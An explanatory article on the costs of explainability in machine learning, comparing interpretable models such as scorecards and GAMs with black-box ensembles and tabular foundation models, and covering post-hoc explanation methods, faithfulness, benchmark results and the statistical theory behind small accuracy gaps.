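# The cost of explainability in AI: accuracy, resources and the needs of different audiences

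## What does it mean to explain a model's decision?

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most when the output is a decision about a person, such as a loan approval or a diagnosis. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, asks in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that people affected by an AI system get enough plain information to challenge the outcome. It also warns that this requirement may reduce accuracy, weaken privacy or security, and raise costs, which may be hardest on small firms. How large these drawbacks are and who benefits depend a good deal on what counts as an explanation.

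### Predictive models and their accuracy

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay. Software sets the numbers in the formula by fitting them to past cases whose outcomes are known. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a house-price model in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025): price = 100,000 + 50 × square metres + 10,000 × rooms + 30,000 × postal-code score. For a flat of 80 square metres with three rooms and a postal-code score of 2, the formula gives 194,000, and anyone can work out by hand that 60,000 of that comes from the postal code.

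A yes-or-no model's error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong, is the obvious measure of its quality but is badly misleading when one outcome is rare. In a teaching example from Google, a model classifies 100 tumours, 9 of them malignant. It catches only one of the nine but is still 91% accurate, the same as a model that always answers "benign".

Many models output a score, and somebody then picks a cut-off. The usual measure for these models is AUC, or "area under the curve" (the curve plots correct alarms against false ones at every possible cut-off). Google's *Classification* describes AUC as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two past borrowers who repaid had scores of 640 and 590, and two who defaulted had scores of 610 and 540. The repayer has the higher score in three of the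 four possible pairs of a repayer and a defaulter, so the AUC is 0.75. It stays at 0.75 whichever cut-off the lender picks, although a cut-off of 600 gets two of the four borrowers wrong and a cut-off of 550 gets only one wrong.

AUC can also overstate a model's performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine where this happened because the test sample included many obvious cases. A small difference in AUC between two models therefore means little unless one knows which cases they were tested on.

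### A loan scorecard and a thousand trees

The following scorecard is invented. A lender approves a loan at 600 points. Every applicant starts from a base of 450 and earns points on four items, and one applicant's form comes out like this:

| Item | Points earned | Maximum | Points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 450 | 450 | 0 |
| Income | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Card use (80% of the limit) | 15 | 70 | 55 |
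| Payment history | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Time at address | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| **Total** | **555** | **690** | **135** |

The applicant is 45 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

An interpretable model is one built to be simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Such models are in use. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a screening score for sleep apnoea with five items: 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more for at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. A doctor can add up the points in her head, and a total above 1 is a positive screen.

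Scorecards belong to a larger family, the generalised additive model or GAM, which has the form

score = constant + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Each x is one input, and each f is a curve giving the points for every value of that input. In the loan example, the constant is 450, and the curve for card use has the value 15 at 80% of the limit. A scorecard's curves are staircases with whole-number steps, but a GAM's curves can have any shape. If the model predicts a probability, one fixed function converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Because the inputs enter separately, a person can draw each curve and read it alone. However, this also means that high card use lowers a poor applicant's score by exactly as many points as a rich applicant's, unless the builder adds a term for that pair of inputs. A term for a pair can still be drawn as a heat map, but most people couldn't read a drawing of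 a term for three or more inputs.

Whether people can interpret a model depends on more than its form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a weighted sum stops being interpretable once hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it, even though people can inspect every weight.

Suppose the same applicant tries a second lender, whose model is an ensemble of a thousand decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions ("is card use above half the limit?") that ends in an answer. Training makes each tree a little different, and the ensemble outputs the majority answer, which here is again a refusal. Someone could trace the application through all thousand trees, but the result, though accurate, would be unusable. A model whose working is too complex for a person to follow is called a black box. Rudin and colleagues also apply the term to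 formulas that are merely secret, such as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that influences bail, parole and sentencing in the United States. Its owner could end the secrecy by publishing the formula.

### Kinds of explanation

The scorecard already explains its decisions. The full table of points is a global explanation, an account of how the model behaves overall, and the applicant's own column is a local explanation, an account of one output. The second lender has neither, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training and which may not match what the model did.

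One approach is to build a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the black box. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes global surrogates, which approximate the black box on all of the training data, from local ones, which approximate it on only part of the data. In both cases the black box still makes the predictions. The lender might train one small tree to copy the thousand-tree ensemble's decisions.

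Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, builds a local surrogate. Applied to the refused loan it would run roughly as follows:

1. Generate a large number of variations on the application, with some of the inputs changed.
2. Run each variation through the ensemble and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the variations closest to the real application.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to those outputs, using only a handful of inputs.

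LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the black box, π measures closeness to the case being explained, L measures how badly g mimics f near that case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The two terms conflict because a longer explanation can match f more closely, but fewer people will finish reading it.

The weights that come out are a feature attribution, a score for how much each input pushed this output up or down. SHAP, the other widely used method, takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. Attributions look more definite than they are, because they depend on the starting point used to measure "up or down". For the same refusal on the scorecard, income contributed the most points after the base (40), but card use lost the most points when measured against the maximum (55).

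A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change, without referring to the model's weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. As the title suggests, producing such a statement doesn't require understanding the model's interior, only searching for a nearby set of inputs that changes the output. There are usually several. Our applicant needs 45 more points, and either card use or payment history could supply them alone. Income and time at address could not supply them even together, since they have only 30 points left to give. The smallest change may also be no help, because many people can pay down a card but nobody can undo a missed payment from last year. Recourse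 means steps that a person can take to get a different decision, and not every counterfactual offers any.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computed.

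They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to "explain" its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because meaningful highlights would signal that an answer was right, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it. So neither better performance by users nor their opinion that an explanation seems right is evidence that the explanation is faithful. A more direct test is to measure how often a surrogate's decisions agree with the black box's. Another is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes.

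Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica, the American news organisation, made this kind of mistake in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS. Race was an important variable in ProPublica's approximation of the tool, and its reporters concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues consider it unclear whether COMPAS depends on race. They add that some mismatch between a surrogate and a black box is inherent in the approach, because a surrogate that copied the black box perfectly could replace it.

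Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, hold that a model transparent by design guarantees an exact account of its own logic. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that researchers took for a readable record of what the model relied on until later work cast doubt on it. The loan scorecard is easy to check because the points add up to 555 and nothing else enters the decision. The doubt is more serious for larger models in which one part looks readable. Jacovi and Goldberg also think complete faithfulness is probably out of reach for any simplified account, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

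### Who wants an explanation

Uses differ sharply. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that developers want explanations for debugging, decision-makers for judging how far to trust a system, and the people on the receiving end for contesting its decisions or seeking recourse. Five audiences cover most of the ground:

- The **engineer** wants to find out what is wrong with the model and fix it.
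- The **lender** wants reasons for each refusal that will stand up later. US law obliges it to send the applicant an adverse action notice, a statement that includes the main reasons.
- The **supervisor**, meaning a bank regulator or similar authority, wants to check that the model as a whole is sound and lawful.
- The **clinician** wants to decide whether to act on this prediction for this patient, and to avoid overreliance, which is accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.
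- The **person affected** wants to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how an engineer can use an explanation. They examined a model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist discussion groups with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An engineer who sees this knows not to trust the model or its accuracy score. A similar finding about a credit model would be little help to the refused applicant, who needs to know about her card balance. Neither explanation would satisfy a supervisor. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors often want rigorous documentation, which may conflict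 with the simplicity end users want.

### Three kinds of cost

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) lists seven costs of explanation. Most involve losing accuracy, spending resources, or disclosing information.

An organisation may lose accuracy when it picks a simpler model so that it can explain it. This is known as the accuracy–interpretability trade-off, though Rudin and colleagues deny that it holds in general. Where it does hold, the lost accuracy may harm people outside the organisation. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, banks have cited explainability as one reason for not adopting better-performing systems against money laundering, so criminal transfers that a black box would have caught may go through. Our second lender avoids this loss of accuracy because a post-hoc explanation does not change the ensemble's predictions, but it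 runs the risk that the explanation is unfaithful.

Resources are engineers' time, computing, storage for a record of each decision, and the delay before a product reaches the market. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2019 that organisations gave cost and resources as their main reason for not providing explanations. Early in the debate, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) noted that there was little data on what it would cost to require explanations from AI systems.

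Giving away information is a separate drawback of explaining decisions, and it can be just as serious when the explanation is accurate and inexpensive to produce. If the first lender published its scorecard, a rival could copy it, and applicants could pay off their credit cards the week before applying and run up the balances again afterwards. The problem is worse in fraud detection, where fraudsters have the most to gain from an explanation. Keeping a record of each decision to explain it later can also conflict with privacy law, which generally calls for personal data to be deleted early. One item on the list of seven doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Giving a reason for one decision puts pressure on the decision-maker to apply the same rule to later cases, which it may not suit.

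## Are interpretable models less accurate in practice?

The belief that readable models predict worse goes back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman published *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He described two approaches to data analysis. Nearly all statisticians, he thought, followed the first, which assumed a simple formula for how the data arose, fitted it, and drew conclusions from the weights. The second treated the process behind the data as unknown and judged an algorithm only by its predictions on new cases. Breiman favored the second. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave a random forest, an ensemble of trees much like the second lender's, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He had helped to develop both methods. Billa and colleagues still cite him in 2026 when they write that black boxes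 favor accuracy over insight.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, later illustrated this idea with a chart in the 2016 announcement of its explainable AI programme. The chart plotted predictive performance against explainability, with neural networks as the most accurate but least explainable method and decision trees at the opposite end. Researchers reproduced the chart widely, although it had no units and was not based on data.

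Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected to the chart in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that the slope mostly disappears when the inputs are already meaningful, such as income and age. Two years later, Rudin and colleagues repeated that most algorithms predict about equally well on tables of data. They extended the claim to images, where they think researchers have built readable neural networks without losing accuracy. They also object to measuring the trade-off on a fixed dataset, as most benchmarks do. On a real project, an analyst who can read the model might notice that a column is wrong, correct it and refit the model, so readability might raise accuracy. Because post-hoc explanations may also be unfaithful to the model, they conclude that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable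 models wherever possible.

The point about frozen datasets is fair, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Benchmarks can neither confirm nor refute it, and post-hoc explanations can also expose bad data, as LIME did with the message headers in the atheism example.

Some older evidence supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the use, and for a lender it can be worth a significant amount of money.

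### Models with at most seven parts

In 2022 researchers tested the claim directly on 90 tables of data, each with a yes-or-no outcome. Their interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums converted into a probability) and lists of rules. Each model could have at most seven end points, weights or rules, a limit taken from psychological research on how many items people can hold in mind at once. The researchers compared these with random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which separate the two outcomes with a curved boundary. They also counted a tree, regression or rule list as a black box if it had more than 50 of these elements.

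Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tumour model from the previous section has 91% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.18, because its precision is 0.5 (one of its two positive predictions was wrong) and its recall is 0.11.

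The best black box beat the best small model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%), but the size of the gap is more informative than the count. When the researchers ordered the datasets from the smallest gap to the largest, they got an S-shaped curve. The difference was small for most datasets, but the black box won by a very large margin on a few at one end, and the small model won clearly on a few at the other. The average gap would therefore describe almost none of the datasets.

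They split the loss into two quantities:

- The **cost of comprehensibility** is the gap between the best black box and the best small model fitted to the real outcomes.
- The **cost of explainability** is the gap between the best black box and its best surrogate, held to the same seven elements. Here the surrogate replaces the black box instead of explaining it.

Suppose the black box has an F1 of 0.90, the small model 0.84 and the surrogate 0.86. The cost of comprehensibility is then 0.06 and the cost of explainability is 0.04. (The second term is much narrower than the everyday sense of the words, since it leaves out staff time, computing and secrecy.)

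On average, the surrogates did slightly better than small models trained on the real data, which is surprising because the surrogates learned from the black box's predictions. The researchers' explanation is that the black box filters out some of the noise in the outcomes before the surrogate is trained on them. The improvement appeared only on datasets where the black box was ahead. The method may explain part of it, though. The researchers used the test data to pick the best of five kinds of surrogate but only three kinds of ordinary small model, so the surrogates had more chances to do well by luck.

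The same problem slightly favours the black boxes in the headline figure, because they too came from a larger pool. The comparison also left out boosted trees, which favours the interpretable models. Boosted trees are ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and they were probably the strongest black boxes for tabular data at the time. But the comparison left out GAMs too, and these are the strongest interpretable candidates.

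### Generalised additive models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, addressed the second omission. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. To avoid favouring methods with better default settings, they searched widely for good settings for each method, which took 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

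A strict trade-off would mean that making a model more readable always makes it less accurate, so good results for readable models on some datasets are enough to refute it. But those results don't show that the average loss in accuracy is zero, and twenty datasets is a small sample given how unevenly the losses fell across the 90.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is one of the strongest modern GAMs. It builds the curve for each input from many tiny trees that use only that input, then adds heat maps for the pairs of inputs that interact most strongly. The result has the same form as the loan scorecard, but with much more detailed curves.

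Billa and colleagues included EBMs in a larger benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Nine of the methods were for regression, which means predicting a number such as a price, and seven were for yes-or-no classification. A method that does both counts twice. In regression they found a clear ranking. EBMs came first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data. Ordinary linear models, single decision trees and methods that copy the nearest past cases came last. The leaders mostly kept their places when the researchers tested them on outcome ranges missing from the training data.

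The methods had no clear ranking in classification. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, an old method, did badly, but the results of the rest overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do best on a dataset from its measurable properties, such as its size or how mixed up the two outcomes are. This worked for regression but not for classification. A lender predicting default therefore has little choice but to fit several interpretable models and compare them. If it gives up on interpretable models after one weak logistic regression, it may miss another that would have been more accurate.

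Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results don't measure how much accuracy is lost relative to a black box. Their closing remark that modern interpretable methods can be competitive in accuracy must rest on other people's comparisons.

One of their methods searches for the smallest tree that still predicts well. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. Each final fit was limited to five minutes on a single processor core, so the extra time would hardly matter to a lender that refits its model every few months. It would matter more for very large tables or a model that needs constant refitting.

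Billa and colleagues also found a trade-off among interpretable models. When they let a linear model use squares and products of its inputs, it predicted better, but its formula had many more terms to read.

### What people could follow in two policy datasets

All these studies assume that a decision tree or a weighted sum is easier to understand than a black box. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested both that assumption and the accuracy claim.

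The researchers used two public datasets. One covers 1,044 Portuguese students, and the task is to predict who will fail so that a school can offer extra tutoring. The other covers about 21,600 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task is to predict which houses are worth at least $645,000 so that tax assessors know where to go. The researchers assumed that staff could deal with only a quarter of the cases in each dataset, so they measured both overall accuracy and precision, the share of correct alarms, among the 25% of cases that the model ranked highest.

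| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The two models are almost equally accurate. But if assessors visit 1,000 of the highest-ranked houses, about 850 of those ranked by the black box will qualify, compared with about 780 of those ranked by the interpretable model. The same dataset and pair of models can therefore support either side of the argument, depending on whether the measure covers every case or only those that staff will act on.

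Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property for their user study. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, and everyone saw a summary of the inputs that mattered most to the model overall. People with a decision tree also got its diagram, and people with a linear regression got its formula. Some people with a black box got a SHAP chart for the case in front of them, and the rest got only the summary. Participants then had to guess the model's output for a student or house and name the model's most important input.

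People did not do better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes by a statistically significant margin on either task, and they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. When asked for the most important input, many people misread the tree diagram and named the input at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, even though the summary showed otherwise. The formula helped people name the most important input but didn't help them much in guessing the output for a particular case. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, since people who called a system confusing were usually worse at guessing its output, except when they had the black box with no chart.

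This is good evidence that untrained readers can't understand a readable model without help, but weaker evidence that black boxes are just as explainable. The summary contained the answer to one task, and Bell and colleagues admit that the question's wording confused some participants, who thought it was about the single case on the screen. Guessing an output is also a modest test, because someone can guess correctly that the first lender will refuse our applicant without being able to find an error in her 555 points, which she would need to do to contest the decision.

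Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable option, but their own figures don't quite support this. The black box that participants used, a random forest, was no more precise in the top quarter than the best interpretable model available to them. Its precision was 0.78 on houses, the same as the decision tree, and 0.70 on students, the same as the linear regression. The seven-point advantage on houses came from XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that no participant saw.

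### The gap to tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons are dated because the best black boxes have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives the network its past loans, their outcomes and a new application, and the network outputs a prediction without further training. This is even harder to follow than the thousand trees, because the lender has no fitted model of its own to inspect.

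Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built the main public scoreboard, *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the others for faults such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. They rate methods with Elo, the chess rating system. A method gains points by beating others on a dataset, and a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings is set at 1,000 points.

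*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a foundation model from the Chinese company Bairong, reproduces the scoreboard as of October 2026. The table shows some of the scoreboard's 99 entries. The last column follows from the Elo formula. Every method except Kumo-Tabular appears in its strongest form, a blend of several versions with different settings.

| Method | Type | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
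|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 70% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 65% |
| EBM | GAM | 1,254 | |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 1,173 | 39% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 18% |

The EBM ranks 58th. It beats the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, so his two grades no longer rule out a readable model that predicts better. It loses to boosted trees about two times in three, and would be expected to beat the best foundation model on roughly one dataset in 58. The top of the table is still changing. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts the November leader, a version of LimiX-2, at about 1,998.

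Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a method that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. The scoreboard also reports how much lower, in per cent, the error of the best method on each dataset is. This gap averages 20.6% for the EBM, 17.8% for XGBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.80 on a yes-or-no task, and the missing 0.20 counted as its error, these averages would put XGBoost at about 0.81 and Kumo-Tabular at about 0.83. This is only an illustration, because the averages mix different kinds of task, but it fits a separate result in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). There, TabPFN, an early model of the same type as Kumo-Tabular, averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, and XGBoost averaged 0.828.

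A good GAM is only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, but the gap with the newest foundation models is noticeably larger. Anyone who said in 2021 that interpretable models lose almost no accuracy on tabular data was comparing them with weaker models than those available now.

TabArena may exaggerate the gap for a lender. Erickson and colleagues deliberately chose datasets where a random split into training and test cases makes sense, which excludes data that change over time, and a lender trains its model on past borrowers to make predictions about new ones. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets that includes splits by date and by group. A foundation model called Causilo leads tuned LightGBM by 370 points on TabArena but by only 179 on BeyondArena. The two scales are not identical, but these leads correspond to expected win rates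 of 89% and 74%. It would be useful to know how EBMs perform on the datasets split by date, where the case for them might be strongest.

### How much can a readable model contain?

The size of the loss depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, which the studies disagree about more than anything else. The 2022 comparison set its limit at seven elements and treated a tree with more than 50 as a black box. Billa and colleagues allowed trees up to six questions deep, which can have 64 end points, so a tree they counted as interpretable could be a black box by the 2022 definition. Bell and colleagues counted a regression on student records with 33 columns as interpretable.

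GAMs are harder still to call interpretable. A GAM fitted to a standard junk email dataset with 57 inputs has up to 57 curves, plus a heat map for each pair of inputs it uses. An engineer could check them one at a time in an afternoon and might well find a mistake, but nobody could hold them all in mind, and they would not help the recipient of a blocked email. A limit of seven elements would rule this model out, but under the looser definition it is one of the best interpretable models available, and most of the accuracy loss against boosted trees disappears. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that the exceptions tend to be datasets where the outcome depends on many inputs in combination.

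Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, describe even a neural network as fully interpretable. They translate its internal signals into short rules, such as "unmarried, at most 37 years old and less than 12 years of education", and its prediction is a weighted sum of the rules that apply. The table compares its F1 score, averaged over the possible outcomes, with those of XGBoost and the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression on four of their seven datasets.

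| Dataset | Tree or regression | XNNTab | XGBoost | Rules behind one XNNTab decision (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Junk email | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3 |
| Hand gestures | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Forest type | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |

On junk email the model looks like a success, because it recovers most of the lost accuracy with only about three rules to read. On hand gestures it closes nearly all of a huge accuracy gap, but it needs 32 rules. On forest type it has 115 rules, with about two conditions each, and XGBoost is still much more accurate. On credit risk a refused applicant would have 19 rules to read, and the model predicts no better than plain logistic regression.

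The rules are also less exact than they look. Elhadri and colleagues find them after training by searching for a description of the cases that set off each signal, and some rules cover less than half of those cases. The weighted sum is exact, but the rules used to describe its parts are post-hoc explanations.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, use "interpretable" in yet another sense. They altered the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A lender could see, for instance, that a refusal rests mainly on twelve earlier borrowers, nine of whom defaulted. On 55 datasets their model predicted about as well as ordinary foundation models, so interpretability in this sense involves almost no loss of accuracy, even among the most accurate models.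 A doctor used to reasoning from earlier patients might find such a list natural. But a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar, and our applicant couldn't learn from a list of twelve other borrowers that her problem is the balance on her card.

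## Why is the accuracy gap often small, and when is it large?

On most tabular datasets, a readable model loses little accuracy, but on a few it loses a lot. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model fitted to past cases will perform on new ones, explains much of this difference.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Part of any model's error is unavoidable, because two borrowers with identical applications can turn out differently. The rest is excess error, and it has two sources. Approximation error arises when even the best model in the chosen class is not good enough (a class is every model of one form, such as all five-item scorecards). Estimation error arises because the data are limited, so the model that did best on past cases is usually not the best one for new cases. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the formula, in which R is the error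 rate on new cases:

average excess error = [R(best in class) − R(best possible)] + [average R(fitted model) − R(best in class)]

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, use this split to study interpretability without defining it. They assume only that some of the available models are labelled interpretable and that the software must choose from those. The best model in the smaller set can't beat the best in the full set, so approximation error stays the same or rises. But a smaller set also gives the software fewer chances to pick a model that fitted past data by luck, so estimation error can fall.

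The net effect can go either way, as these invented figures show:

| | Scorecard | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | 20% | 20% |
| Approximation error | 1% | 0% |
| Estimation error with 1,000 past loans | 1% | 4% |
| **Total with 1,000 loans** | **22%** | **24%** |
| Estimation error with 100,000 past loans | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Total with 100,000 loans** | **21.1%** | **20.4%** |

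The scorecard wins for a small lender and loses for a large one.

A standard bound shows how class size and data interact. For a class of N models and m past cases, there is a 95% chance that every model's error on new cases exceeds its error on the past cases by at most

√((ln N + ln 40) / 2m)

With 1,000 cases, this allowance is about 9 percentage points for a class of a million models and 27 points for a class of 10^60. With 100,000 cases, it shrinks to 0.9 and 2.7 points. These are upper limits, and a large class can fall far below them. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* reports that widening a neural network can make its predictions both more accurate on average and more stable from one training sample to the next. Tabular foundation models may avoid the penalty in another way, since most of their training happens before they see the lender's data, and this would help to explain their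 lead.

### Rashomon sets

Approximation error is small if the readable class contains at least one good model. Breiman noticed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. The Rashomon set of a class F is every model f in it for which

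L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong 28% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 29% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set.

Models in the set can differ greatly. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) fitted several to loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The last three columns of the table show how much a model's error measure rose when one input was scrambled.

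| Model | AUC | Outside risk score | Recent credit enquiries | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The additive model, which combines several small scorecards into one, is readable and did at least as well as the rest. A single decision tree with seven end points also matched the boosted trees' accuracy of about 72%. Our refused applicant lost more points for card use than for anything else, but in the table card use matters a great deal in one model and not at all in another that is just as accurate. A faithful explanation of either model would therefore describe how that model works, but not necessarily why people default.

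### Why a large set should contain a simple model

The argument of Semenova and colleagues resembles a fact about maps. If no point on a map is more than a kilometre from a pin, then any field big enough to hold a circle of one kilometre's radius must contain a pin, although a long strip 100 metres wide may contain none. The map is a large class of complicated models, the pins are the simple models within it, and the field is the Rashomon set. The steps are:

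1. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ of it, where distance measures how far two models' outputs differ.
2. Suppose the set has room for B separate balls of radius δ.
3. Each ball then contains a simple model, so the set contains at least B of them.

The proof also needs the error measure to be smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar errors.

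Semenova and colleagues calculate figures for a cruder version, in which the simple models are a random sample of the complicated ones. If 1% of 100,000 complicated models are nearly as good as the best, there is at least a 99% chance that the best of 526 simple models comes close to the best of the 100,000, within limits that depend on the amount of data. If 5% are nearly as good, 104 simple models are enough, and if only 0.1% are, 5,156 are enough.

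The researchers acknowledge that real scorecards are not a random sample. They all share the same form, so they may all miss the same pattern. No one can check the key condition directly, because it concerns errors on unseen cases. The best practical sign of a large set is that several very different methods perform about equally well. That is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

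### Noise

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that Rashomon sets are often large because outcomes are noisy. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that no application form records. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Models therefore do worse on new cases than their results on past cases suggest.
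3. The analyst notices this on held-back cases and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is close to its best model, because deepening the trees adds bad trees faster than good ones. Among so many good models there may be an even simpler one.

Randomness in outcomes can shrink the accuracy gap between two models. Suppose one model is wrong for 5% of borrowers and another for 15%, and then chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. An error rate of e becomes 0.2 + 0.6e, so the models are now wrong 23% and 29% of the time, and the gap falls from ten points to six. The gap is also harder to detect, because on 500 test cases the standard error of the better model's measured error rate rises from 1.0 to 1.9 points.

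How the noise affects the choice of model depends on its source. If the 20% were clerical mistakes in the lender's records, the better model would still classify 95% of borrowers correctly and the simpler one only 85%, so the noise would have hidden a real loss of accuracy. If what happens to borrowers is itself partly random, there is no hidden correct answer for the better model to find, and the case for the simpler model is much stronger. Semenova and colleagues suspect that real data contain both kinds of noise.

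They prove that random errors in the outcomes increase the variation in step 1. They also prove step 4 for decision trees under certain assumptions, including that some of the inputs are nearly useless. Much of the remaining support is experimental. When they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. The 2022 comparison on 90 tables is consistent with this. The black boxes' lead tended to be smaller on datasets with more irrelevant information, and larger where no straight boundary could separate the two outcomes.

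Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems from noise-free ones. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a complicated network can keep improving until it is almost never wrong. Her own work on predicting manhole fires in New York used very noisy data, with some records dating from the 1880s, and boosted trees did no better than logistic regression. She also cites a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley's scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman dismissed this result as an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

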